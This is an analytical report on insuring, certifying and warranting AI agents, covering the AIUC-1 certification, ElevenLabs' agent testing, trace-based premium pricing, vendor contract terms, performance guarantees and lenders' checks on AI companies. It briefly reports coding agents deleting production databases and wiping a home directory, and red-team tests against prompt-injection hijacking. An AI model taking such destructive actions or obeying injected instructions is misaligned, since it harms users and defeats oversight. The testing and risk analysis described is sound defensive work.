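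Human approval for sensitive actions is optional in this example. The standard also makes it optional to monitor each category of risk and to flag high-risk outputs for human review. An insurer could reasonably insist on all three for an agent that can move large sums.

None of the 51 requirements sets a level that the agent must reach. The one on hallucinations, for example, requires a third party to evaluate them every three months but sets no maximum rate. According to Limebear, the process does produce pass and fail rates for each category of risk. TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), which summarizes an interview with AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, reports that AIUC scores compliance and then issues a pass-or-fail certificate. Somebody therefore has to decide what score is good enough, but customers can't find that score in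 the requirements. Two agents could have the same certificate even if one resists 96% of attacks and the other 99.9%, which would mean the first fails 40 times as often.

The July release also contains two requirements aimed largely at coding agents. Under the first, the company must detect passwords and access keys in prompts, keep them out of generated code and store them securely. Under the second, it must have safeguards against known vulnerabilities in the code the agent writes. Xu and colleagues cite accidents in which coding agents deleted production databases and wiped a user's home directory. These come under the general requirements on unauthorized actions and unsafe tool calls, not the two for coding agents. An underwriter of a coding agent should therefore ask for the results of the tool-call test first.

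### Who tests, who audits and who decides

Schellman, the first auditor that AIUC accredited, describes a process of four to eight weeks in which AIUC looks for gaps in the company's policies and safeguards, helps the company close them, and then tests the agent. Helping companies prepare for a test that AIUC itself runs is good for safety but makes the result less independent.

Outside auditors examine everything else. BSI, the British standards body, audits governance, policies and operational controls. Sensiba, a provisionally accredited accounting firm, says an auditor must review the production code, configuration and logs. Such a review gives much better evidence than a questionnaire because the auditor can see whether, for example, a cap on refunds is in the payment system.

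According to AIUC's response to the FSB, AIUC reviews the auditor's material along with its own test results and issues the certificate. Limebear writes instead that the auditor decides. AIUC's account is presumably right, since the certificate is its own.

A certificate lasts 12 months, with new tests every quarter. A vendor that updates its agent weekly will release about 13 versions between tests. AIUC recommended to the FSB that banks reassess an agent after any material change, such as a new model version, system prompt, tool, permission or approval threshold. If the bank can show that the rest of the system is unaffected, it needs to retest only the part that changed. An insurer could put the same list in its policy and require the vendor to report each change.

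In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit, and to ask which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered. The vendor chooses both the auditor and what the audit covers, so it could certify its simplest agent while selling a more powerful one.

Zeltser's other concern is that AIUC accredits the auditors itself, without outside supervision. A partnership announced in October 2026 might help. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that AIUC has joined with the AICPA, the US accountants' professional body, to offer an assurance certification for AI systems and agents. The AICPA already governs SOC 2, the widely used security audit on which AIUC modeled its standard.

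### From test to policy at ElevenLabs

ElevenLabs's voice agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 categories of risk before the company announced its insurance on 11 February 2026 (ElevenLabs, 2026). The tests simulated documented failures of other AI systems, such as hallucinations and hidden instructions that hijack an agent. ElevenLabs says the results confirmed that its agents were robust.

The agents faced an average of 417 tests per category. If they passed all 417 in one category, that would be evidence of a failure rate below about 0.7% for attacks of that kind. Any failures would raise this bound, and ElevenLabs' announcement doesn't include the pass rate.

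According to TBPN Digest, a company like ElevenLabs then names the three to five risks that matter most to it and buys insurance for those. The ElevenLabs policy covers hallucinations that cause financial loss, data leaks, and unauthorized advice. AIUC uses its test score to design a policy with traditional insurers, who carry the risk. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that safer systems get better terms. Kvist expects AIUC to lose money at first while it collects data, so the early discounts for safety must be based largely on judgment.

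ElevenLabs' announcement doesn't include the insurer's name, the coverage limit or the premium, so outsiders can't tell how much the test results affected the price or whether the insurer asked for anything beyond the certificate.

It is also unclear how far the tests apply to ElevenLabs' customers' agents. The company says its platform powers more than three million agents, which is over 500 for each test. Customers give these agents their own instructions and connect them to their own systems. AIUC told the FSB that a provider's certificate does not show that a specific use is properly configured.

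Customers can get their own certificates, and ElevenLabs says its platform already meets up to 75% of the requirements. Limebear reports that the Italian property site Immobiliare.it certified its agent in four weeks, with less than two hours of engineering work to configure the tests. A customer without a certificate may want to ask whether the policy would pay for a mistake by its agent.

### AIUC's own interest

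AIUC writes the standard, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser considers this combination of roles the most important question about AIUC-1. A strict standard would turn away some of the companies that AIUC wants as customers for certification and insurance. AIUC's founders answer that its insurance business gives it a reason to be strict, because AIUC would directly bear losses on certified agents.

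This answer would be more convincing if AIUC paid the claims. According to TBPN Digest, traditional insurers currently hold the risk. AIUC would suffer if those insurers lost money and stopped working with it, but that could take years. In the meantime, the insurers have more reason than AIUC to examine the tests.

AIUC disclosed to the FSB that it has a "commercial interest in the adoption of third-party assurance". Its statement of interest describes its certification business but doesn't mention that it sells insurance. AIUC also warned that reliance on a few assurance providers could create "correlated false confidence".

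*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, by Trout and colleagues, discloses in its list of affiliations that four of its authors work for AIUC, including Trout, the corresponding author. The report notes that authorship does not imply agreement with every claim, except in Trout's case. It recommends that reinsurers encourage insurers to use certain standards when they judge risks, possibly as a minimum requirement for cover. AIUC would benefit from this. Testing agents still seems sound, because insurers would otherwise have to rely on what applicants say about themselves. But recommending a particular standard requires evidence that agents certified under it cause fewer losses.

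### Must the system reach a measured level?

A company may show an insurer other certificates, and the insurer needs to know whether they depend on how well the agent performs.

Accredited bodies certify under ISO 42001, the international standard for managing AI, that a company has a management system with policies, leadership reviews and documentation. The standard doesn't require any particular level of performance. A company could meet it even if one in ten attacks on its agent succeeded, provided it had a process for finding and handling such failures.

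The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, is voluntary guidance. Nobody certifies companies against it, so a vendor's claim to follow it is the vendor's own assessment.

STAR for AI is an assurance program run by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit. Under its audit guidelines for AI application providers, auditors inspect contracts, the scope of internal audits, and records of testing. They can confirm that tests took place, but the company decides what results are acceptable. The program's public registry can also list certificates from partners. For example, the Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Alpharun* (2025) shows an AIUC-1 entry for a maker of sales-coaching software. An underwriter has to open a listing to find out whether anybody has tested the agent.

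| | What it examines | Does it require outsiders to test the agent? | Does it publish a level the agent must reach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 | The agent's behavior and the company's safeguards | Yes, every quarter | No |
| ISO 42001 | How the company manages AI | No | No |
| NIST framework | Nothing, since it is guidance | No | No |
| STAR for AI | The company's controls and records | Only for a partner certificate such as AIUC-1 | No |

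A certified management system is useful to an insurer because a company that notices a fault in an hour will lose less than one that takes a week. But certification doesn't show how often faults occur, so an insurer that receives only an ISO 42001 certificate should also ask for test results.

### Armilla's evaluation

Armilla also evaluates systems before it insures them. *First-of-Its-Kind Insurance Targets Costly AI Hallucinations in Customer Service and Beyond* (March, 2025) describes it as a provider of both assessments and insurance. Like AIUC, Armilla judges the system while other insurers, in its case at Lloyd's, bear much of the risk. Armilla has published more about the evaluation's role in pricing than about the tests themselves.

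The evaluation could matter even more when somebody makes an insurance claim, because it could help settle what "as intended" means in Armilla's policy. Suppose Armilla's evaluators find that a support agent answers 95% of test questions correctly, and a year later the figure is 85%. The earlier result would be good evidence of what the vendor intended, especially if the policy referred to it. A buyer should therefore ask for a copy of the evaluation, including the test questions and the version of the agent that was tested, so that somebody can repeat it.

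### Pricing each session from its log

All of these checks assess an agent as a whole. Xu and colleagues propose instead to estimate each session's risk separately, using its trace, the log of what the agent did. They call this "trace-economic underwriting". Logs of past sessions would determine the premium, and the log of the current session could trigger a human check before a dangerous action.

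The method first sorts each action into a class, such as reading, writing, deleting or moving money. It then scores the action on five features:

- how hard it is to reverse
- how much it could affect
- how uncertain the agent is
- when it comes in the session
- how clearly the log would show that the agent caused any harm

The first feature multiplies a weighted sum of the other four. Reading a file has an irreversibility of zero, so its score is zero however uncertain the agent is. The risk of the whole session, R, and the chance of a failure, p, are

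R = 0.6 × (average score) + 0.4 × (average of the worst scores)

p = 1 / (1 + e^(3 − 6R))

In the paper's main example, a coding agent repairs a date parser and then migrates a live database. Eight of its ten actions change nothing and score zero. Editing the parser scores 0.081, and the migration scores 0.621 because it overwrites live records without a trial run. The average score is 0.070, so R = 0.6 × 0.070 + 0.4 × 0.621 = 0.29, and the chance of a failure is 22%. With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is $6,453. The premium is 1.05 times the expected loss, plus 30% of the average loss in the worst 5% of cases (the CVaR), plus $50. Xu and colleagues put the CVaR at about $18,300, which gives a premium of $12,324.

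This CVaR is too low. If there is a 22% chance of losing $29,200, the worst 5% of cases are all failures, so their average loss is at least $29,200. The premium should then be about $15,600. No sensible customer would pay either premium to insure one session when a human review for this kind of customer costs $80 by the paper's own estimate.

The decision to intervene also depends on how many actions the second part of R counts. The example counts only the worst action, but the paper's general rule is to average the worst 20%, which would be two of the ten. That lowers the chance of a failure to about 13%, below the example's 15% threshold for intervening, so the system would have let the migration go ahead.

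#### How well it predicts losses

Xu and colleagues tested the prices on 25,000 simulated sessions. The customers ranged from read-only users, with an average of $2,000 in exposed assets, to financial departments with $250,000. A single price for everybody differed from the expected loss by an average of $17,700 per session, compared with $569 for prices based on the logs. The single price also overcharged low-risk customers by $17,000 to $20,000 per session, which would lead to adverse selection.

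The $569 figure is weak evidence about real agents because risk can be estimated almost perfectly from the simulated logs. The simulation first draws each session's true chance of failure, then generates the scores of its actions by adding a little noise to that number. The correlation between the estimated and true rankings of the sessions is therefore 0.948. On 5,000 real logs of coding agents, the score did much worse. Given one failed session and one successful one, it would identify the failed one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A neural network trained on the logs reached only 68%, so the score's simplicity isn't the only problem.

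The researchers also priced 1,000 real coding sessions, assigning each to one of the four types of customer. For software companies, calibrating prices on the other types cut the average error from $4,067 to $271. But no insurer has paid claims on these sessions, so the researchers used their own rules to set the "true" losses, and the small error shows that the prices agree with those rules.

To check whether the rules are reasonable, an expert reviewed suggested labels for 300 real coding sessions and accepted 295 unchanged. This is encouraging, although reviewers are more likely to agree with an answer they are shown than to reach it independently. The expert fully endorsed the reason given for the loss in 54% of the sessions and partly endorsed it in the rest. The audit did not test the dollar amounts, and Xu and colleagues say their results are evidence about which policies work better,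 not about what premiums should be.

Accurate prices were also not enough to keep the simulated insurer solvent. When premiums included 30% of CVaR, as in the database example, they covered claims and costs only 23.8% of the time. Charging for the full CVaR raised this to 79.8%, but fewer customers bought the insurance.

The method's results for intervention are more promising. On the 1,000 real sessions, it recommended a check in 18.8% of cases and reduced CVaR by 72%, to $3,069. A simple rule that stopped every deletion, database change and financial action intervened in 25.7% of cases and left a CVaR of $5,018. These amounts depend on the same invented losses, but the comparison between the method and the rule depends less on the exact size of those losses. An insurer could use the method to decide which actions need human approval long before trusting it to set a premium.

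Even then, the method works only for an agent with a defined role, meaning a fixed type of task and limited permissions. An insurer can compare one database migration with a thousand others, but it has no comparable logs for an agent that may do anything its user asks. Xu and colleagues conclude that a general-purpose agent is not insurable in itself. A company that wants cover for one would have to divide the agent's work into narrower roles and keep a separate record for each.

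## Warranties that vendors give their customers

Vendors rarely guarantee the accuracy of their valuations. Most AI companies promise their customers very little about accuracy, so insurers often have no guarantee to back.

### The usual terms

Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, business customers receive the company's models and their output "as is". Anthropic expressly declines to promise that the output is accurate, complete or free of errors. The customer must decide whether an answer suits its purpose, and must warn its own users to check factual statements before relying on them. Even in cases of negligence, neither side can recover lost profits or other consequential losses from the other, or more than the customer paid in the previous 12 months.

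The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement has similar limits, though they don't apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct. OpenAI warrants that its services will match their documentation "in all material respects". This would help a customer if the documentation stated an error rate. Otherwise the customer has little to rely on, because OpenAI declines to promise that output will be accurate. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) make customers responsible for what its agents do on their behalf, including any purchases.

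Suppose the valuation vendor builds its product on a base model and pays the supplier $120,000 a year. A faulty update to the base model lowers P10 to 84%, and the vendor owes the lender $700,000 under its guarantee. Even if the vendor proved that the supplier broke the contract, it would recover at most $120,000. The supplier might also argue that the $700,000 is a consequential loss, for which it owes nothing. A vendor that guarantees its product's accuracy therefore takes on most of the base model's risk, the same risk that Trout and colleagues want insurers to exclude.

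Mack, in *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*, compared AI contracts with ordinary software subscriptions, using data from TermScout, a company that rates technology contracts:

| Share of contracts that | AI vendors | Software subscriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Cap the vendor's liability | 88% | 81% |
| Cap the customer's liability | 38% | 44% |
| Warrant that the product matches its documentation | 17% | 42% |
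| Commit the vendor to obey all applicable laws | 17% | 36% |

Mack describes the AI contracts only as a sampling, so the percentages are rough. Still, liability caps are clearly normal for all software, and AI vendors are less than half as likely as other software vendors to promise even that the product matches its documentation.

*Negotiating AI Provisions in Commercial and Technology Contracts*, a 2026 article from the law firm Morgan Lewis, reports that large buyers are starting to push for performance-based warranties because agents now do more work without a human making the important decisions. Vendors resist some of these demands, and the terms are changing slowly.

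### Copyright indemnities

Large providers promise to protect customers from copyright claims. If somebody sues a paying customer, claiming that Anthropic's training data or a model's output infringes intellectual property rights, Anthropic defends the case and pays the judgment, and the 12-month cap on its liability doesn't apply. OpenAI gives business customers a similar indemnity for output, and Google Cloud covers claims over both training data and output.

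These promises have exclusions too. OpenAI doesn't pay if the customer should have known that the output was likely to infringe, ignored OpenAI's safety features, or modified the output. A publisher that edits the text before printing it could therefore lose its protection.

In Mack's data, only 33% of AI vendors indemnify customers against intellectual property claims, so the promise is much less common among smaller companies. It is still about twice as common as a documentation warranty. One likely reason is that a provider knows what it trained its model on, and few customers are sued. Wrong answers are far more common than lawsuits, and the losses they cause depend on how the customer uses the answers. A copyright indemnity gives the customer no information about how often the model is wrong.

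### A performance guarantee, clause by clause

Richpanel sells AI agents that answer shoppers' questions for online stores. Under Richpanel's *50% Resolution Guarantee*, a new customer can get its money back if the agents resolve fewer than half of eligible conversations in the first 30 days.

A conversation counts as resolved if the agent closes it, no employee steps in, and the shopper doesn't reopen it within 72 hours. This metric shows how much work the agent saves the staff, which is probably what most stores are paying for. But it doesn't measure accuracy. A conversation still counts as resolved if the shopper gives up, believes a wrong answer, or starts a new conversation about the same problem.

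The measurement period is short, so the store has no claim if the agent gets worse in the third month. A small store's result also depends partly on luck. With 300 eligible conversations, an agent whose long-run rate is 53% has about a 14% chance of falling below 50%, and one whose long-run rate is 47% has about a 16% chance of reaching 50%.

Richpanel calculates the rate from its own analytics, whereas in Kennedy's tests the vendors don't see the sale prices. The store can ask for the figures. After a claim, Richpanel has ten business days to supply the counts and show which conversations it excluded. Richpanel pays if both sides agree that the agents missed the threshold. If they disagree about which conversations were eligible, they first try to settle it themselves and then use the dispute procedure in their contract.

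The store must supply its procedures and past conversations, and it may not materially change the agent's instructions, tools or permissions during the 30 days without written agreement. Most of this is reasonable, since the agent needs the store's returns policy to explain it to customers. However, a store could lose the guarantee if it notices the agent approving the wrong refunds and rewrites the agent's instructions before getting that agreement.

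The exclusions can matter more than the threshold. Richpanel excludes from the resolution rate spam, conversations during another company's outage, languages the agent wasn't set up for, and anything outside the agreed procedures. Suppose a store receives 10,000 conversations and the agent resolves 4,200, or 42%. If 2,000 of the unresolved conversations fall under an exclusion, the rate rises to 52.5% (4,200 out of 8,000), and Richpanel owes nothing.

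The store can get a refund or credit of its subscription fees for those 30 days if it claims within 15 business days after the period ends. Setup fees and add-ons are not refundable, and taking the refund ends the subscription. The guarantee doesn't compensate the store for the agent's mistakes. If the agent gave shoppers $20,000 in refunds they weren't entitled to, the store would bear that loss.

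### A guarantee worth $1 million

The software company Intercom promises to pay a customer $1 million if its customer-service agent, Fin, doesn't reach a 65% resolution rate. Fin's average rate is 76%. Only customers with more than 250,000 conversations a month can apply. At that volume, luck changes a month's rate by only about 0.1 percentage points, so Intercom will pay only if Fin really performs worse than average for that customer.

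Intercom charges for each resolution. If the price were $1, a customer with 250,000 monthly conversations and a 65% resolution rate would pay about $160,000 a month, so the $1 million guarantee would equal about six months of fees. Because the fee and the guarantee both depend on the number of resolutions, a broad definition of "resolved" would increase Intercom's income and make a payout less likely. Customers therefore have good reason to check that definition before applying.

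Intercom offers smaller customers a different guarantee, advertised as up to $1 million back with "no questions asked". Under Intercom's *Fin Guarantee* (2025), a new customer must use Fin in at least 250 paid conversations and request the refund within 90 days. The refund is limited to what the customer paid for Fin. Intercom may refuse any request it considers to be in bad faith, and it may withdraw the offer at any time. One advantage over Richpanel's guarantee is that the customer only has to be dissatisfied, so nobody has to measure anything.

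### Warranties with an insurer behind them

A start-up with $500,000 in the bank can't pay $100,000 each to 20 customers. Such a firm is judgment-proof, meaning its assets are too small to pay the damages it could cause. Its customers have good reason to doubt a large guarantee, even a sincere one.

Armilla sells a warranty product to AI vendors. The vendor promises in its contract that the model will meet an agreed target on a metric such as accuracy, bias or a business outcome, and the warranty pays for the remedy if the model falls short. Armilla's *AI Insurance Tailored to Your Needs* names Chaucer, Greenlight Re and Swiss Re as backers. Munich Re's aiSure can similarly back a vendor's guarantee.

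One of Armilla's customers is MKIII, whose model helps banks and credit unions decide which loans to approve. Armilla tested the model's performance, fairness and robustness, and the warranty pays if accuracy drops below the thresholds that Armilla verified. This improves on Richpanel's guarantee because an outsider has tested the model before anyone relies on the promise. But accuracy is harder to measure for loans, because it can take years to find out whether a borrower repays, and nobody learns whether a rejected applicant would have. A bank should ask what outcome the warranty uses to score the model, and whether the warranty lasts long enough for that outcome to be known.

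Armilla's *Protecting AI Solution Developers with Guaranteed Performance* presents the warranty as a "third-party-backed signal" of quality. It gives the example of a company that hesitated to buy a contract-review tool until the vendor obtained a warranty on the tool's accuracy. Patricia Thaine, the chief executive of Private AI, says in a testimonial that Armilla's verification and warranty helped speed up sales talks with large companies. Armilla chose these examples, so they are evidence that some vendors find the warranty useful for selling, but they don't show how often it helps.

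### Why a warranty can be a signal

Golding, in *Warranties as Signals of Product Quality*, credits a 1977 economics paper by Spence, among others, with showing that a warranty can inform buyers about quality they can't observe themselves. The argument depends on the warranty costing more for a vendor whose product fails more often.

Suppose two vendors sell similar products. One vendor's product has a 2% chance of failing during the contract and the other's has a 10% chance, but customers can't tell which is which. A warranty that pays $100,000 after a failure costs the better vendor $2,000 on average and the worse one $10,000. If customers pay $6,000 extra for a product with the warranty, the better vendor would gain $4,000 on average by offering it and the worse vendor would lose $4,000. At any extra price between $2,000 and $10,000, only the better vendor gains by offering the warranty,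 so customers can take it as evidence of quality.

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) argues that if a good seller can gain by offering a warranty, buyers will suspect a seller that doesn't offer one. This puts pressure on every seller except the worst to offer a warranty. Most AI vendors don't seem to feel that pressure, perhaps because so few of their competitors offer warranties.

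A warranty is a weak signal of quality if it pays much less than the customer would lose. Suppose a failure costs the customer $300,000 and the warranty pays $100,000. Without a warranty, a customer of the worse vendor expects to lose $30,000. A customer of the better vendor expects to lose $4,000 after the warranty payment, so it would pay up to $26,000 extra. The worse vendor would expect to pay out $10,000 under the same warranty, so it can profit by copying the warranty if the extra price is higher than that. When vendors charge as much as customers are willing to pay, the warranty prevents profitable copying only if it covers the customer's whole loss.

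A refund of a $1,000 monthly fee falls far short of that. The refund costs these two vendors an average of $20 and $100 respectively, so even the worse one should offer it if doing so lets the vendor charge over $100 more or brings in a few new customers.

Golding also points out that some customers never claim. If only half do, the $100,000 warranty costs the good vendor $1,000 instead of $2,000, and the bad vendor $5,000 instead of $10,000. A short deadline can reduce claims in this way, which makes the warranty easier for a bad vendor to copy.

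### How insurance can remove the signal

Insurance makes a start-up's warranty credible, but it can also make the warranty cost better and worse vendors the same. Suppose half the vendors are better and half are worse, and an insurer that can't tell them apart charges each one $6,000 to cover a $100,000 remedy. If customers pay $8,000 extra for the warranty, both kinds of vendor gain $2,000 by offering it. Customers are still compensated if the product fails, but the warranty no longer helps them choose a product.

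The insurer can restore the signal by testing the products and refusing to cover those that fail. Suppose every better product passes, but so do some of the worse ones:

| Worse products that pass | Warranted products that are worse ones | Average failure rate of warranted products | Break-even premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 2.0% | $2,000 |
| 10% | 9% | 2.7% | $2,700 |
| 30% | 23% | 3.8% | $3,800 |
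| 100% | 50% | 6.0% | $6,000 |

A customer who buys a warranted product therefore relies on the insurer's test. If the test is useless, as in the last row, a warranted product fails as often as one chosen at random. The insurer also has its own reason to test, because charging every vendor $6,000 leads to adverse selection.

A deductible preserves part of the warranty's signal of quality even without a test. If each vendor pays the first $50,000 of a remedy itself, the insurer can break even by charging every vendor $3,000. The warranty then costs the better vendor $4,000 on average and the worse one $8,000, so only the better vendor gains if customers pay an amount between those two for the warranty. A customer could reasonably ask how much of a remedy the vendor would pay itself.

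### The customer's own care

A warranty can also create moral hazard for the customer, as insurance does for a vendor. Suppose a store can spend $3,000 for its staff to review an AI agent's work, cutting the chance of a $100,000 loss from 6% to 2%. Without a warranty, the review saves the store an average of $4,000, which is more than it costs. With a warranty, the store will pay for the review only if the warranty covers less than $25,000 of the loss.

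Cooper and Ross analyzed this problem in 1985 under the name double moral hazard. Both the vendor's care and the customer's care affect the chance of failure, and neither side can fully observe what the other does. A partial warranty gives both a reason to be careful. But according to the previous argument, a warranty might have to cover the whole loss to keep bad vendors from copying it. *Warranties as Signals Under Consumer Moral Hazard* studies the two problems together.

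A vendor can instead offer a large remedy and make the review a condition of the warranty. Richpanel's rules about onboarding and instructions have a similar purpose. But every duty gives the vendor a possible reason to refuse a claim, so the customer should make sure it can prove it did what the contract required.

### What happened with cybersecurity warranties

Security companies have offered such warranties since 2014, when WhiteHat Security promised customers a refund and up to $250,000 of their costs if hackers got in. Security software, like AI, is hard for buyers to check because it may appear to work until an attack succeeds.

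Woods and Moore examined 15 of these warranties in *Cyber warranties*. Ten covered only defects in the product, and the vendor would only repair or replace it. The other five covered some of the consequences of an attack, with limits from $10,000 to $5 million. Four paid for costs such as investigating the attack and notifying customers, and the fifth paid only ransoms. None covered regulatory fines or claims by third parties.

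Most of the warranties also required "proper" maintenance or something similar, without defining it. Vendors with more precise conditions tended to offer higher limits, and one required customers to give up the ability to change the product's settings. Exclusions varied widely. A back-up company excluded breaches caused by weak or stolen passwords. A firm that reviews source code covered only attacks that used publicly known vulnerabilities.

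Woods and Moore conclude that the warranties transfer too little risk to fix the market. But they think the terms discourage exaggeration, because a vendor has to state which failures it will pay for. A customer can trust an advertised feature more if the warranty covers its failure.

*Lemons and Liability* (Woods, 2023) tested whether better products come with warranties. Woods, who then worked for the cyber insurer Coalition, collected about 13,600 customer ratings of 31 products that protect computers and other devices. The five products with warranties averaged 4.81 stars out of five, compared with 4.46 for the others. This fits the signaling argument, but the evidence is fairly weak. With only five products in the warranty group, one or two popular ones could account for much of the difference. Ratings also reflect factors such as customer service, and Woods acknowledges that buyers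 find it hard to judge how well a product stops attacks, even after installing it.

The security company CrowdStrike said in 2022 that it had not paid any claims in the four years since it introduced its warranty. Coalition, which sells insurance that covers similar losses, considers this proof that such warranties are largely marketing. It could also mean the product works well. To tell the difference, one would need to know how many of CrowdStrike's customers suffered a breach and why the warranty didn't pay.

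The finding about narrow terms applies well to AI, since Richpanel's guarantee has a small remedy, a list of exclusions and duties for the customer, as many of the security warranties do. The customer ratings are less relevant to AI because they concern a single type of security product.

AI warranties have an advantage over security warranties when a product's errors can be identified quickly. Security breaches are rare and can have several causes, and Woods notes that investigators often can't agree on a single one. A fraud detector's misses are frequent enough to count, and nobody has to explain them to check a guarantee that it will catch 98% of fraud. If an outsider does the counting, such a guarantee could be a much better signal of quality than a security warranty.

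When an agent does open-ended work, it can be hard to establish what caused a failure. If a store's agent invents a refund policy, a vendor whose warranty covers only the model can blame the store's instructions or documents.

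## How lenders check AI companies and AI credit models

A lender to an AI company mainly checks whether the company can repay the loan. A bank that uses an AI model to approve loans or value collateral has to examine the model, because the bank bears any losses from the model's errors.

### Checks before a loan to an AI company

Start-ups often borrow from venture lenders, which finance young companies that have raised money from investors but may not yet make a profit. Larger companies can borrow from private credit funds, which lend investors' money directly. Runway Growth's *Venture Debt Review* (2026), a venture lender's survey of its own market, reports that early-stage companies can borrow sooner than before, but only if they have strengths such as good-quality revenue, healthy margins, loyal customers or contracted cash flow. A valuation model's P10 could affect all of these, but a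 lender wouldn't see it directly in any of them.

Venture lenders also rely on investors' judgment. Lawyers at Lowenstein Sandler (2026) explain that a recent investment reassures lenders, and that having institutional investors among the shareholders is "somewhat a requirement". The new money makes repayment more likely, but it is weak evidence that the product works, because investors can accept a much higher chance of failure than lenders can.

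To check that revenue is real, a lender can trace a sample of sales from the contract to the invoice to the payment in the borrower's bank account. It also has to estimate how much of that revenue will continue. Lenders to software companies usually look at annual recurring revenue (ARR), often calculated as one month's subscription revenue multiplied by 12. This calculation works badly when customers pay by use. Suppose an AI company earns $500,000 in its busiest month and $300,000 in an average one. Its ARR is $6 million based on the busiest month and $3.6 million based on the average, so a lender willing to lend half of ARR would offer $3 million or $1.8 million. Thomvest's *The Term Sheet That Didn’t Change (And Why That’s the Story)* reports that some companies in lenders' portfolios moved a meaningful share of their bookings to usage-based pricing within 18 months of launch.

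Lenders judge product performance mostly by whether customers renew. Thomvest puts first-year churn, the loss of customers, at around 30% for AI companies in lenders' portfolios, compared with low single digits for established software. It also reports net dollar retention, which is what last year's customers pay this year as a percentage of what they paid last year. This was above 120% for customers with contracts worth at least $100,000 a year, but only about 80% for customers with $50,000 contracts for the same product. If retention stayed at 80%, revenue from existing customers would fall to 51% of its starting level after three years, possibly before the borrower had repaid the loan.

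Both groups bought the same product, so its accuracy probably doesn't explain much of the gap in retention. Large customers may find it harder to switch or get more help setting the product up. So although retention is a good measure of what lenders care about, it doesn't show much about how well a model works.

A lender that wants to know why customers stay can call them. UT Ventures' *AI Company Due Diligence Framework* (2026), a checklist for investors, suggests asking a company to name its three biggest business customers and say what they use the product for every day. The lender can then ask those customers whether the company's answer is true, whether they count the product's errors, and whether they plan to renew. A customer's own error counts could be better evidence of the product's performance than anything in the company's accounts.

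Calls and payment records are only useful if the customers are genuine. Debevoise's *DOJ Signals AI Prosecution Priorities with Charges Against AI Technology Company Executives* (2026) summarizes the indictment of two former executives of iLearningEngines, which sold AI-driven training software. Prosecutors allege that sham customers accounted for at least 90% of the $421 million in revenue the company reported for 2023. The company allegedly sent money to these customers, which sent it back as payment for software. A lender that traced a sale to the bank account would have found a real payment, so to detect the scheme it would also have had to check what the company paid out. The executives also allegedly lied to lenders in calls and meetings and sent one lender a false contract confirmation.

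Impersonation is another danger. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York accused executives of GigaTrust, which was not an AI company, of impersonating a customer, an auditor and a lawyer to deceive investors and lenders (*Former CEO, CFO, And VP Of Email Security Company Charged*). A careful lender would find each customer's telephone number independently and look up who owns the customer.

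Some lenders may also arrange a technical review. UT Ventures recommends a live demonstration with inputs that the company hasn't seen in advance. This is a good way to check that the product exists, but it provides little evidence of accuracy. Under the calculation used for missed frauds, ten correct answers out of ten support a claim of only about 74% accuracy. A reviewer could learn much more by scoring the product on several hundred of a customer's past cases, though this takes longer and the customer has to agree.

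### What the loan agreement adds

After deciding to lend, a lender asks the borrower to confirm important facts in the contract's representations. An article in National Law Review suggests tailoring these for AI companies to cover the borrower's right to train on customer data, the legality of its data sources, and the absence of known misuse of its models. It warns that standard checklists may miss these issues. Such representations help protect the lender if the borrower loses a lawsuit or turns out not to own its main asset. They don't cover accuracy, so a lender that cares about P10 would have to add a representation about it.

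Covenants are promises the borrower must keep throughout the loan. The law firm Sidley describes two common financial covenants. A leverage covenant limits debt to a multiple of profits, so it is of little use for a start-up that has no profits. A loan-to-value covenant limits the loan to a share of the collateral's value, such as 80%. Sidley suggests that lenders could adapt the loan-to-value covenant to AI companies by using the value of their intellectual property or proprietary technology.

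Suppose a lender provides $4 million against software valued at $5 million. If a competitor releases a much better model and the software's value drops to $2 million, the loan is twice the value of the collateral. The borrower has broken the loan-to-value covenant, but it is probably also losing customers and can't repay. The lender would then own software that few people want. To value the software properly, a valuer would need to know how well the model performs, so the covenant could bring a performance test into the loan. It wouldn't if the valuer simply multiplied revenue by some number.

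Lenders can also require a borrower to keep a minimum amount of cash. In 2024, iLearningEngines disclosed that its lenders had raised its borrowing limit from $40 million to $60 million and required it to keep at least $12 million with East West Bank, which acted for them. A borrower could meet this covenant by leaving a fifth of the loan in its account, so meeting it doesn't show that the borrower has customers. The covenant mainly helps the lenders by leaving some cash for them to recover.

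A performance problem can take months to reach the lender. Suppose the valuation vendor has $10 million in ARR from annual contracts, with equal numbers up for renewal each month, and its loan requires ARR of at least $8 million. In January, P10 drops from 90% to 84%, and from then on 30% of customers leave when their contracts end. If the vendor wins no new customers, ARR falls to $8 million after eight months. If monthly reports arrive 30 days late, the lender learns of this in the ninth or tenth month, and the vendor may have borrowed more by then.

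A covenant to report P10 every quarter would have warned the lender in April. It would cost almost nothing if the vendor already measured P10 for its customers or its insurer. The vendor would probably accept it more readily than a covenant that let the lender demand full repayment over a few percentage points.

When a borrower breaks a covenant, the lender can often refuse to lend more, renegotiate the terms or demand early repayment. A lender with security over the borrower's bank accounts may also be able to take the cash in them.

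### Builder.ai

Builder.ai was a London company whose platform helped businesses create smartphone apps. It had raised more than $450 million from investors, including Microsoft and the Qatar Investment Authority, and its valuation had reached about $1.5 billion. In October 2024 it took a $50 million secured loan from the Israeli firm Viola Credit and two other lenders.

Sun, in *Startup Builder.ai overestimated sales by 300% to key creditors*, reported that the company had told its lenders to expect $220 million in revenue for 2024. The estimate then fell twice:

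| When | Revenue estimate for 2024 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Before the loan | $220 million | The company's forecast |
| December 2024 | About $100 million | A new round of due diligence by the board |
| Early 2025 | About $50 million | An independent audit |

The board became suspicious in December because the founder and chief executive, Sachin Dev Duggal, asked for more money so soon after the loan. By February it had pushed him out and approved $75 million in new funding. The Financial Times, quoted in The Pragmatic Engineer's *Builder.ai did not “fake AI with 700 engineers”*, reported that provisional accounts also cut 2023 revenue from $180 million to roughly $45 million.

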